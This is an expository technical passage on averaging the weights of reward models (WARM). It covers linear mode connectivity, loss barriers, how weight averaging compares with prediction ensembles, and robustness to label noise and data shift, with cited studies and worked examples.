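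Fine-tuning copies of a pretrained network is like separating them very late in training, since they share all of pretraining. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this case with an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They fine-tuned the classifier twice on each of several new datasets, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick drawings. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on each dataset from random weights.

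There was no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some mixtures of them were slightly better than both. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes and had similar internal features. On a feature-similarity measure with a maximum of 1, two networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays scored 0.82 in an early layer, while two trained from scratch scored below 0.01.

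Fine-tuned networks also ended up closer together, as these distances between the weights of two runs show:

| Dataset | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

The chest X-ray results make it doubtful that closeness alone explains why the networks can be averaged. The networks trained from scratch were only about a quarter farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, yet they had a barrier between them. Neyshabur and colleagues even found a small barrier between two checkpoints of a single X-ray run from scratch.

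### Valleys and ridges

Whether averaging works depends on the shape of the loss as well as the distance between the networks' weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and the loss is w². Two runs that stop at w = 1 and w = −1 both have a loss of 1, and their average, w = 0, has a loss of 0. If the loss is instead (w² − 1)², the same two runs have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1. The average is worse in the second case because that loss has two valleys with a ridge between them, whereas w² has only one valley.

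Researchers often call such a valley a basin. Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a region where the loss is nearly constant, weighted averages of two points stay inside, and the loss rises beyond the edge. For two networks fine-tuned on photographs, they found a basin with a mean error rate of 21.1%. The error at individual points differed from that mean by less than 0.4 percentage points on average.

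A valley can make the average better than its members. If the loss near two networks a and b is a quadratic bowl, then

$$L\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}\Big) = \frac{L(a)+L(b)}{2} - \frac{1}{8}\,(a-b)^\top H\,(a-b)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, a measure of how steeply the bowl curves. The last term is never negative in a bowl, so the midpoint is at least as good as the mean of the two. It also grows with the distance between the networks, until they are so far apart that the loss between them no longer looks like a bowl.

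A plausible explanation for why pretraining keeps every run in one valley is that it settles what each hidden unit does, and fine-tuning then adjusts the units without reassigning them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found evidence consistent with this in image and text models. When two networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint, the features in each layer of the averaged network were roughly the average of the two networks' features. This does not hold for the toy network. For x = 3, the hidden units of the two copies give (3, 0) and (0, 3), whose average is (1.5, 1.5), but the hidden units of the averaged network give (0, 0).

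If this held exactly up to the final score, there could be no loss barrier between reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of the gap between two scores, so the loss at the average gap can't exceed the average of the losses. Suppose one member scores the preferred response 2 points higher and another scores both responses equally. Their losses are 0.13 and 0.69, which average 0.41. The average gap is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31.

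Accuracy has no such guarantee. Given two pairs of responses, two members might each rank one pair correctly by a margin of 1 and the other wrongly by a margin of 2, with their mistakes on different pairs. Each member is 50% accurate, but averaging their scores gives a gap of −0.5 on both pairs, so the combination ranks both wrongly. The example is contrived, but it shows that the accuracy inequality Ramé and colleagues rely on would not follow even if the features averaged perfectly, so it has to be checked on real reward models.

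### Evidence from reward models

WARM's members share not only pretraining but also much of their supervised fine-tuning and the same probed output layer. Ramé and colleagues tested whether this was enough by taking pairs of members trained on the summarization data and measuring the accuracy of mixtures from λ = 0 to λ = 1. They used four kinds of pair:

- two checkpoints from one run, after 8,000 and 10,000 steps
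- two runs with identical settings but a different order of data
- two runs with different learning rates, 1e-4 and 4e-5
- two runs that started from different checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning, after 8,000 and 12,000 steps

In all four cases, the mixtures were more accurate than the linear interpolation of their members' accuracies. Accuracy was measured on the out-of-distribution test set, so the members remained connected on unfamiliar text.

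All the accuracies in these curves lie between about 75.8% and 76.5%. With differences this small, four pairs can't establish how much averaging helps in general, but they are much better evidence that averaging does no harm. A reward model that scores at random is right half the time, so a barrier like those between networks trained from scratch would have caused an obvious drop toward 50%.

A group of networks may average badly even if a straight path of low loss connects every pair. Three networks can have low loss along all three sides of the triangle between them but higher loss in the middle. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found small increases of this kind among text classifiers. For WARM, the test of selection orders eases this worry somewhat, since the average of all ten members was about as accurate as the smaller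 averages.

Ramé and colleagues ran another check on dialogue data from Anthropic, in which people had compared responses for helpfulness or for harmlessness. They trained two members on both kinds of comparison together. Mixtures of the two were again above the straight line, on the helpfulness validation data and on the harmlessness validation data. This matters because the summarization labels came from an AI model, and a result that held only for AI labels would be less useful. (They also mixed members trained on helpfulness alone and harmlessness alone, which is a harder test of merging.)

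The inequality failed on one set of data. Ramé and colleagues deliberately swapped 25% of the training labels and measured accuracy on the swapped pairs alone, where the mixtures fell below the straight line. This failure is desirable because high accuracy on those pairs means reproducing wrong labels. The mixtures stayed above the line on correctly labeled training pairs, validation pairs and unfamiliar pairs. Connectivity therefore depends on the dataset as well as the two networks, and a developer should measure it on correctly labeled data.

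### Fine-tuned networks that are not connected

Shared pretraining is not always enough. Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, fine-tuned for text classification. All the runs for a task started from one pretrained checkpoint and used the same settings except for the random seed, which changed the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer. Some pairs of the resulting classifiers still had large barriers between them.

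In one task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, although it uses nearly the same words. A classifier that only checks for shared words will get the first case right and the second wrong. Juneja and colleagues used a diagnostic set of such misleading pairs to pick the five classifiers that relied least on shared words and the five that relied on them most.

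Classifiers within each group were connected, but a barrier separated the two groups. It appeared in the loss on ordinary test data, without any misleading sentences. In a wider analysis, the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger group took account of grammatical structure but had its own shortcuts based on that structure. Classifiers that detect duplicate questions split in a similar way. More training didn't generally bring the groups together. Some classifiers near the boundary drifted toward the larger group, but those near the center of either group settled there more firmly.

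Juneja and colleagues also looked for a reordering of units that would remove the barriers. Using their alignment method, they found that the units already matched best in their existing order. Another reordering may still remove the barriers, but the simplest reading is that these networks solved the task in different ways, not in the same way with their units reordered.

Reward models could have a similar problem. One member might judge mostly by length and another mostly by content, both with good accuracy on the original preference data, and their average might fall in a high-loss region between them. WARM's tests found no sign of this. One possible reason is that its members all start with the same output layer, whereas each BERT classifier started with a random one. That would also fit the exception that Ramé and colleagues noted for members without linear probing. But the two studies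 also differ in model size, task and other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) created such differences on purpose. They added a small box to each image in a standard dataset, and the box's position indicated the correct label. Networks trained with the boxes learned to rely on them, while networks trained without them had to use the picture itself. No straight path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, even after the units were reordered. A curved path did, but it doesn't help with averaging because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

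They also took networks trained with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a large learning rate, the network stopped relying on the box, and a barrier appeared between it and the original network. With a small or medium learning rate, it kept using the box and stayed connected to the original network. In one experiment, 60% of the original training images had a box, and the researchers fine-tuned the network at a small learning rate on 2,500 images without boxes. When they replaced the picture but kept the box, the network still gave the label that matched the box 90.1% of the time.

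This experiment compares a network with its own fine-tuned version, so it doesn't directly measure whether two fine-tuned networks are connected. Wortsman and colleagues' failed averages at high learning rates are closer to that case. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must rely on different cues if no reordering removes the barrier between them, but they proved this only for a simple network with one hidden layer. Networks that rely on different cues can still be connected in special cases, though the paper's experiments suggest this is rare.

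If they are right, connectivity has a drawback, because the members that average well are mostly those that solve the task in similar ways, and such members are also likely to share shortcuts. Ramé and colleagues concede that if every member scores summaries mainly by length, WARM will probably do so too.

### Training settings, architecture and pretraining

The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, can also break connectivity. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) trained pairs of small networks from the same random weights, with the data in different orders. For a network with one hidden layer, the barrier on test data was 0.05 percentage points with plain stochastic gradient descent at a high learning rate. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the barrier was 2.86 points at a high learning rate and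 0.06 at a medium one. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training reduced Adam's barrier at the high learning rate to 0.23 points. Deeper networks and harder datasets tended to have higher barriers.

The most striking case was an eight-layer network with no ReLU or other nonlinear function between its layers. It can only compute a linear function of its input, but its output depends on the product of all eight layers' weights, so averaging the weights doesn't average the outputs. The barrier was about 74 points with Adam at the medium learning rate, compared with 0.06 with stochastic gradient descent. These results are a reason for caution because WARM's members train with Adafactor, which also adapts its step sizes. But the results come from networks without pretraining, and WARM's tests showed no barrier at learning rates up to 1e-4.

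Reward models with different architectures cannot be averaged because their weights do not match one-to-one. Models with the same architecture but separate pretraining do have matching lists of weights, but averaging them fails for the same reason as averaging the toy network with its swapped copy. Ramé and colleagues therefore limit WARM to models with shared pretraining, while a prediction ensemble can combine any models that output a score.

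A developer could first reorder the units of one network to match the other. In the toy case, swapping the units back makes the two networks identical. Reordering has also worked for some image classifiers. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2024), earlier researchers used it to remove the barrier between two separately trained ResNets, and found that wider networks were easier to align and deeper ones harder. WARM avoids the problem by keeping the units in matching order throughout.

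### Recent results and missing proofs

*Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) describes the known cases of linear mode connectivity as few. The cases it lists include members that differ in data order, training settings, intermediate datasets or rewards, but the members always start from shared weights. The paper extends the list to members trained with different self-supervised algorithms, which learn from unlabeled data, and these also have a common starting point.

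In one experiment, four copies of a pretrained image model each received extra training with a different algorithm and were then fine-tuned on labeled images. Among the 64 mixtures tested, some of which were single models, the most accurate on each of eight test sets combined more than one model, and the least accurate was a single model. This suggests that models can differ in quite fundamental parts of their training and still be averaged successfully. It is unclear whether reward models would tolerate as much variety, because the experiment used only images and the extra training was short.

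In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) studied networks without a common starting point. They found low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models, also trained independently, that match images with captions. But the paths were not straight, and building them required repeated retraining along the way. Citing earlier work, they report that straight paths typically require either shared early training or a reordering of units.

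The theory is less complete than the experiments. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* proves that two networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer, trained separately from different initializations, are linearly connected with high probability after their units are reordered. For deeper networks, the proof assumes that the weights of different units are statistically independent, which is true at random initialization but may not be true after training. The proof does not cover reward models, which are deep transformers, start from pretrained weights and need no reordering.

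Zhou and colleagues come closer to the case of fine-tuning. They made a first attempt to prove that averaging two networks' weights also averages their features, and linked the result to how flat the loss is and how far apart the networks are. This fits the idea of a shared valley, but a developer can't use it to predict which learning rate or how many training steps will push a member out of the valley. Ramé and colleagues report connectivity between reward models as an observation supported by experiments, without a proof.

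The missing theory matters less to a developer because failure is easy to detect. Evaluating the averaged model once on held-out preference pairs and comparing it with its members will reveal a large barrier. If the average does badly, averaging and testing the members two at a time can show which of them is separated from the others by a barrier. Ten members make only 45 pairs, and none of these tests requires training.

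## Is averaging weights the same as averaging predictions?

Averaging weights is nearly the same as averaging predictions, as long as the members' weights are close together. The averaged network then gives each response roughly the mean of the members' scores, and Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods rank summaries about equally well. But they base part of their case for WARM on the small remaining difference. They argue that weight averaging reduces the influence of whatever only a few members have learned, including wrong labels those members have memorized, much more than a prediction ensemble does.

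### Why nearby networks agree

Take two members with weights φ₁ and φ₂, and let Δ = φ₂ − φ₁ be the difference between them. The averaged network has weights φ_λ = (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂. A Taylor expansion around φ_λ approximates each member's score by the averaged network's score, a slope term and a curvature term:

$$r_{\phi_1} \approx r_{\phi_\lambda} - \lambda\, g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

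$$r_{\phi_2} \approx r_{\phi_\lambda} + (1-\lambda)\, g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)^2\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

Here g holds the first derivatives of the score with respect to the weights, and H the second derivatives, for one particular prompt and response. The ensemble takes a share 1 − λ of the first line and λ of the second. The slope terms cancel, the curvature terms add up to ½λ(1 − λ)ΔᵀHΔ, and so

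$$r_{\phi_\lambda} - \big[(1-\lambda)\,r_{\phi_1} + \lambda\, r_{\phi_2}\big] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

Averaging weights and averaging predictions therefore agree to first order. For a given pair of models, the difference between the two methods is largest around an equal mixture, and halving the distance between the models' weights reduces it to about a quarter.

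For example, suppose a network with two weights computes the score r = w·v·x, and the two members have (w, v) = (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). Each member outputs 0.96x, so the ensemble does too. The averaged weights are (1, 1), which give 1.00x. In the formula, Δ is (−0.4, 0.4) and ΔᵀHΔ is −0.32x, so the predicted gap is 0.04x. This is exact because the score has no higher-order terms. With members at (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), the gap shrinks to 0.01x.

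The averaged network can also score lower than the ensemble. Members at (1.2, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.8) output 1.44x and 0.64x, with a mean of 1.04x, while the averaged network again outputs 1.00x. For this network, the averaged network's output minus the ensemble's equals the negative covariance of w and v across the members, times x. The averaged network therefore scores higher when one layer's weight rises as the other's falls, and lower when the two rise and fall together.

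The approximation is not useful if the members are far apart. For example, an ensemble of the four-weight network from the previous section and its swapped copy still outputs x, but averaging their weights equally gives a network that outputs 0.

WARM's members are evidently close enough. Ramé and colleagues tested four kinds of pair. In all four, the averaged network's accuracy on unfamiliar summaries stayed close to the ensemble's as λ went from 0 to 1, and was slightly higher. However, two models can be equally accurate and still give different scores.

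### What an ensemble can and cannot fix

If the two methods nearly agree, the theory of ensembles also applies to weight averaging. The variance of a mean of M predictions is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M². This gives the variance and covariance terms in the earlier error formula for *Diverse Weight Averaging*. Averaging leaves the squared bias unchanged.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues also studied which of these terms grows under a diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear, and under a correlation shift, where the inputs look familiar but the right answers to them have changed. They showed that a correlation shift adds to the bias. They also showed that, for very wide networks and training examples that hardly affect one another, the variance grows as the test inputs move away from the training inputs. Averaging should therefore help with a diversity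 shift and do little about a correlation shift. New inputs can also add to the bias if they lie outside anything the training data covered.

A policy can cause both kinds of shift during reinforcement learning. When it drifts into an unfamiliar style, the members tend to disagree about the text, and averaging removes some of that disagreement. The padded answers in Gao and colleagues' example are a correlation shift, which averaging can't fix if every member rewards length.

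Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, ran an experiment that separates the two cases. They added colored patches to images of handwritten digits. During training, the color of a patch always indicated the digit. At test time, each patch had an 80% chance of taking a random color.

In one version, the 32 patches varied independently at test time, and different networks relied on different patches. A single network was 49.3% accurate, and an ensemble of 16 was 64.9% accurate. In the other version, all the patches in an image had the same color, so there was only one shortcut to learn. A single network was 27.9% accurate, and an ensemble of 16 was 27.8% accurate. These ensembles averaged predictions, but Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues report that weight averaging also fails on a similar dataset, where the link between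 color and label reverses at test time.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the successful case with a picture of a brown dog on grass. One classifier associates grass with cows and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Another associates brown fur with camels and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their mean scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 correctly favor dog. Averaging preserves the dog score, which reflects reliable evidence that both models use, and halves the score that each shortcut gives to the wrong animal. Lin and colleagues also found many such corrections in practice when they averaged the weights of CLIP with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet.

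### Which does better on image benchmarks

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues compared both kinds of averaging on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs and clip art, and the test always uses a domain that the networks did not train on. These are the mean accuracies over the five datasets:

| Starting output layer | Best single model on validation data | Ensemble of 20 | Weight average of 20 |
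|---|---|---|---|
| Random, but shared | 64.6% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Linear probing | 65.6% | 67.2% | 67.6% |

The weight average and the ensemble both gained at least 1.6 points over the single model, and they never differed by more than 0.4. Linear probing improved the weight average by 0.8 points and the ensemble by only 0.1. This fits the exception Ramé and colleagues noted for WARM, since probing keeps the members close together and only the weight average depends on that.

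Without probing, the weight average beat the ensemble on three datasets and did worse on the other two, where a few bad runs pulled it down. Selecting members by validation accuracy recovered most of the drop.

The weight average's small lead in the second row is harder to explain. If weight averaging were only an approximation to an ensemble that takes less compute, we would have no reason to expect it to do better. Lin and colleagues point out that the error formula can't be used to distinguish the two methods, because all their differences fall in a remainder of unknown sign. Ramé and colleagues saw the same slight lead in their reward models and in earlier work on images, and looked for an explanation.

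### Features that only some members learn

Their explanation adapts a model by Lin and colleagues, in which a response has features that are each evidence about whether it is good. The reward model has two layers. The first selects some of the features, and the second gives each selected feature a weight. Training is random enough that different runs select different features, and p_j is the probability that a run selects feature j.

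Let f_j be 1 if a member selects feature j and 0 if it doesn't. In this model, the best output layer also gives the feature a weight of f_j, so the feature contributes f_j × f_j to the member's score, multiplied by a constant for the feature's strength. Since f_j is either 0 or 1, f_j × f_j equals f_j.

A prediction ensemble averages this product over the members. With many members, the mean of f_j approaches p_j, so the feature gets a weight of p_j. Weight averaging takes the mean of each layer separately and multiplies afterwards. Each layer's mean approaches p_j, and the feature gets a weight of p_j²:

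$$r_{\text{ENS}} \to y\sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{WA}} \to y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2$$

Here y is +1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one, and |z_j|² is the strength of feature j.

Suppose 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another. The ensemble gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9. The weight average gives them 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81. This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the common feature favors response A, ten features that are each learned by 10% of runs favor response B, and all the features are equally strong. The ensemble then scores B higher, by 1.0 to 0.9, while the weight average scores A higher, by 0.81 to 0.10.

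Ramé and colleagues think that memorized labels work like the rare features. To fit a wrong label, a run has to learn some incidental detail of that pair of responses, and different runs will probably learn different details. The weight average would then discount those details heavily, while the ensemble would keep more of them. In their experiments with deliberately swapped labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did.

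A bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full strength under both methods. Weight averaging even makes it stronger relative to features that only some runs learn. If all the members reward length and half of them also reward accuracy, length counts for twice as much as accuracy in the ensemble and four times as much in the weight average.

This second answer is closely related to the Taylor argument. The difference between the two weights, p − p², is the covariance between the layers across members, as in the two-weight example. It is positive here because a member that selects a feature in the first layer also uses it in the second. Lin and colleagues show that the same holds approximately for a fine-tuned network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Weight averaging and ensembling differ only in the terms that multiply a change in one layer by a change in the other.

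### How well the assumptions hold

The model makes several assumptions that real reward models don't meet.

**The number of members.** The p² result is a limit for infinitely many members. If k out of M members learn a feature, its weight is exactly k/M in the ensemble and (k/M)² in the weight average. The expected value of the second is p² + p(1 − p)/M, so a small soup discounts rare features much less:

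| Members averaged | Feature with p = 0.9 | Feature with p = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.055 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.019 | 43 |
| No limit | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |

The ensemble's ratio is 9 throughout. WARM with six members would therefore get less than half of the theoretical advantage, though that would still be large if the rest of the model were right.

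The model treats selection as all-or-nothing, so a member that hasn't learned a feature has no trace of it in either layer. But fine-tuning usually adjusts features that pretraining has already built. Suppose both layers begin with a weight of 1 on some feature, and one member in ten raises both to 1.1. The feature's total weight in that member goes from 1 to 1.21, so the ensemble's weight rises by 0.021. In the averaged network, each layer has a weight of 1.01, and the total rises by 0.0201. Weight averaging therefore shrinks the rare change by about 4%, not the 90% implied by p². The full reduction applies only to features that are new in both layers.

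WARM's shared output layer weakens the effect further. If all the members put the same output weight on a feature, the covariance between the layers is zero, and averaging weights gives exactly the same result as averaging predictions. Linear probing gives every member the same initial output layer. Fine-tuning then changes that layer, but any strong discount probably still comes from interactions between deeper layers.

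Ramé and colleagues note that in a network with L layers, a feature learned by a fraction p of the members would have weight p to the power L, because it would have to be retained after averaging in every layer. With 24 layers, a feature that 90% of members learn would keep only 8% of its weight. An averaged network that lost this much would behave very differently from an ensemble on ordinary text, and WARM's accuracy curves rule that out. The formula is therefore a better guide to which features lose weight than to how much they lose.

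The model treats features as orthogonal, but length, detail and politeness tend to occur together. Suppose a rare feature (p = 0.1) overlaps by half with a common one (p = 0.9), and the output layer follows the same rule as before. The part of the output layer that responds to the common feature will also respond to the rare one. The rare feature's weight is then 0.145 in the ensemble and 0.055 in the weight average, so weight averaging reduces it by a factor of less than three, compared with ten when the features don't overlap.

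Lin and colleagues assume unlimited training data and say that no model fits label noise in their setting. Ramé and colleagues use the output-layer formula from that setting to explain memorized labels, which can only arise when data are limited. The general argument may still be right, but the original proof doesn't cover memorization.

### Are rarely learned features the bad ones?

All of these assumptions affect the size of the discount. The discount is an improvement if the rare features are mostly noise, but weight averaging also removes any subtle signs of quality that only a few runs learn.

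Ramé and colleagues compare their idea to research on invariance, which looks for features that predict the right answer in several environments, on the grounds that such features are more likely to be causal. WARM keeps the features that recur across runs, but the runs all use the same preference data, so a shortcut in that data is likely to recur in all of them. Agreement between runs shows that a feature is easy to learn from that dataset. It is much weaker evidence than agreement across environments that the feature will predict the right answer on other data.

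Lin and colleagues offer a different reason, which they call a conjecture. There are probably many unreliable features and only a few reliable ones, and each model learns a limited number, so two models are more likely to share a given reliable feature than a given unreliable one.

Their simulations show what follows if it is true. In each case, two models classify inputs after a severe shift, in which an unreliable feature has a 90% chance of taking a random value:

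| Features learned by each model | Features in common | Single models | Ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reliable, 3 unreliable | None | 86.6%, 86.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 2 reliable, 3 unreliable | 1 reliable, 1 unreliable | 86.6%, 86.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| 5 reliable, 20 unreliable | 4 reliable, 1 unreliable | 94.3%, 93.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The two methods perform identically when the models share no features, and weight averaging is clearly better when they share mostly reliable ones. (A formula elsewhere in the paper puts the ensemble slightly ahead in the middle row, but a direct count of the possible errors agrees with the simulation.) The first two rows also show that the diversity of the members can matter more than the choice of method. Sharing two features lowered both methods' scores by about 3 points, ten times the difference between the methods.

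Lin and colleagues could not test the conjecture directly, because nobody can list the features a real network uses. They instead compared weight averaging with ensembling as ways to combine CLIP with a version of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both models should have learned reliable features of ImageNet's categories, and weight averaging did better than ensembling on five variants of ImageNet. It did no better on datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet should have added few useful features. These results fit the conjecture, but other differences between the two groups of datasets could also explain them.

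### Newer comparisons

Two recent papers compared weight averaging with ensembling for models that had learned different things, which is a harder case than WARM's. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used value models, which are closely related to reward models. A value model predicts, for each possible next token in an unfinished response, the reward that the finished response will get. Adding these predictions to a language model's own token scores steers it toward better responses.

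Xie and colleagues trained separate value models, based on Llama-2 7B, for goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They combined pairs of these models in varying proportions, averaging either weights or predictions, and measured the rewards of the resulting text. They also tried "implicit" value models, which derive their predictions from how much reinforcement learning has changed a policy's probabilities.

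For helpfulness against harmlessness, the merged models and the ensemble achieved nearly identical combinations of rewards. For helpfulness against humor, the ensemble was slightly better with ordinary value models and about equal with implicit ones. For two measures of summary quality, the merged implicit model was better than the ensemble. On a measure of the whole range of reward combinations, merging the ordinary value models lowered the score by at most about 1.9%. The merged models also responded more predictably when the user changed the balance between the two goals. These results suggest that the approximation works well even when the members have different objectives, although the experiments measured the text the models produced, not how closely their scores agreed.

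Both methods did worse in the other comparison. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, studied a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, using synthetic data labeled by a language model. They fine-tuned four specialists, each with extra training for one skill, such as ignoring instructions planted in the text. Averaging the four specialists' weights kept 52% of their gains (95% interval 38% to 64%), while six kinds of prediction ensemble kept between 26% and 54%. Only the ensemble that used the most confident member's prediction matched the weight average.

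This is a rough test of the p² argument, since only one member in four trained for each skill. Taken literally, the argument gives a skill a weight of 1/4 in an ensemble and 1/16 in the weight average, so the average should have kept much less, but it didn't. The result doesn't refute the theory, because accuracy is not proportional to a feature's weight and the specialists shared most of their training data. It does suggest that weight averaging doesn't necessarily suppress a skill that most members lack.

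Khan and colleagues also averaged four models that differed only in their random seed, a setup closer to WARM. The average was 0.3 points more accurate than its members, with an interval from −0.6 to +1.3, but the test was too small to detect a gain of the size that Ramé and colleagues report.

### How training length affects the average

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) also give some idea of when the approximation starts to fail. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, they applied the error formula from *Diverse Weight Averaging* to language models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one model for each of five areas, including mathematics and code, and saved checkpoints at 25% to 500% of the training length that minimized each model's validation loss.

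As training continued past that optimum, bias fell but variance and covariance rose. A plain weight average did best when its members had trained for only 25% to 75% of the optimal length. By 500%, it had lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy. The loss barrier between members grew steadily but remained moderate, so Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the drop more to noise in the individual members than to a loss of connectivity.

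Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They derive an upper bound on a merged model's error with two parts. The first part bounds the error on the training data and shrinks with more training steps. The second bounds the additional error on new data and grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the learning rate. The best training length for merging is therefore intermediate, and may be shorter than the best length for each model alone. In their experiments with thousands of image classifiers, merged models likewise improved and then got worse as training length increased.

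Both papers merge models trained for different tasks, whose weight changes are more likely to conflict than those of reward models trained on one dataset. The warning is still relevant to WARM, because its members probably train on each preference label several times. The training length that makes each member most accurate may not produce the most accurate average. Saving a few earlier checkpoints from every run would make this easy to check.

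## How much accuracy does averaging add when labels are wrong or the data change?

Averaging two reward models produces a model that is slightly more accurate on unfamiliar text, by less than one percentage point in Ramé and colleagues' main comparisons. The averaged model also repeats fewer of the wrong labels in the training data, at least when the errors are random. Mistakes that labelers make consistently are a harder problem, because each of the original models learns them.

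### The summaries and their labels

Variants of GPT-3 wrote the Reddit summaries used for training. PaLM-L labeled them in pairs, generating step-by-step reasoning before choosing the better summary. It judged every pair once in each order, because a language model may favor the response that comes first. Ramé and colleagues would have preferred human labels but used this cheaper method because earlier work had found that it performs about as well as human labelers.

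The PaLM-XS models generated the summaries for the 92,000 out-of-distribution pairs at a high temperature, which makes their output more varied. Some of these models had only been pretrained. The task and the labeling method stayed the same, so the main change is the source of the summaries. Accuracy on this set measures how often a reward model agrees with PaLM-L, which isn't quite the same as how often it agrees with people.

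### Unfamiliar summaries

Ramé and colleagues published most of their accuracy results as plots, so the percentages here are approximate readings from the axes. With the original labels, the two-member averages and the individual members all score between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging therefore improved accuracy over either member by at most about 0.7 points, or about 640 of the 92,000 pairs.

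The gain is small but probably real, since chance would be unlikely to produce even half of it. The averaged model and each member score the same pairs, so only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If such pairs made up 10% of the test set and all pairs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.1 points.

Averages of more models were slightly more accurate. With up to ten models, all the accuracies lie between about 75.2% and 76.8%. The individual models in the two-model tests were already at least 75.8% accurate, so no average can have beaten them by more than about one percentage point.

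Using a larger reward model improved accuracy much more than averaging did. Ramé and colleagues trained one from PaLM-XS to provide the control reward, and it was 80.1% accurate on the same 92,000 pairs, at least 3.3 points above any average of the smaller PaLM-XXS models. The comparison favors the larger model a little, since it had separate pretraining and belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the test summaries. Still, a developer who can run a larger reward model should probably do that first. The developer can then apply averaging to the larger model too, without making it slower to run.

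### Earlier results with images

Experiments on image classifiers led researchers to expect that averaging would help with unfamiliar data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet twice with different random seeds and averaged the two networks. They repeated the experiment with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that favors weights in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

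| Network | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, first seed | 79.32% | 45.09% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, second seed | 79.16% | 45.12% |
| Average of the two | 79.78% | 46.46% |
| SAM, first seed | 79.61% | 43.78% |
| SAM, second seed | 79.59% | 43.79% |
| Average of the two | 79.85% | 44.44% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the average beat its better member by 0.5 points on ImageNet and by 1.3 points on the shifted images. The 1.3-point gain is larger than any in the two-member reward model tests, but the image classifiers also had many more errors to correct. They were wrong on about 55% of the shifted images, and averaging removed 2.4% of those errors. For a reward model that is wrong on 24% of pairs, a gain of 0.7 points would remove 2.9% of the errors. As a share of errors, the reward model gains are therefore roughly in line with the image results.

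SAM roughly halved both gains. This fits the bowl-shaped approximation of the loss, in which averaging two networks helps more when the loss curves more sharply between them. SAM finds flatter regions, so averaging should help less.

The learning rate mattered more than averaging two seeds. Wortsman and colleagues also report single models trained at learning rates of 3e-5 and 1e-5, with three strengths of image alteration. The lower rate raised accuracy on the shifted images by 2.9 to 4.8 points. Averaging two models from a poorly chosen training setup is a fairly weak remedy for changed data. Larger soups can do more, as the 72-model CLIP experiment showed, partly because they combine many different settings.

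### Swapping a quarter of the labels

In the experiment with 25% of training labels swapped, Ramé and colleagues also compared the average of two members with an ensemble of the same two. Their main test used two members with identical settings, and they repeated it with eight other pairs.

On the swapped training pairs, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. The ranges below cover the members, the averages and the ensembles together.

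| Where the pairs come from | Main test | Eight other pairs of members | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, swapped labels | 45–49% | 32–57.5% | Clearly lower |
| Training, correct labels | 89.4–90.2% | 83.5–90.5% | Slightly lower |
| Validation | 76.6–77.8% | 74–79% | Similar or higher |
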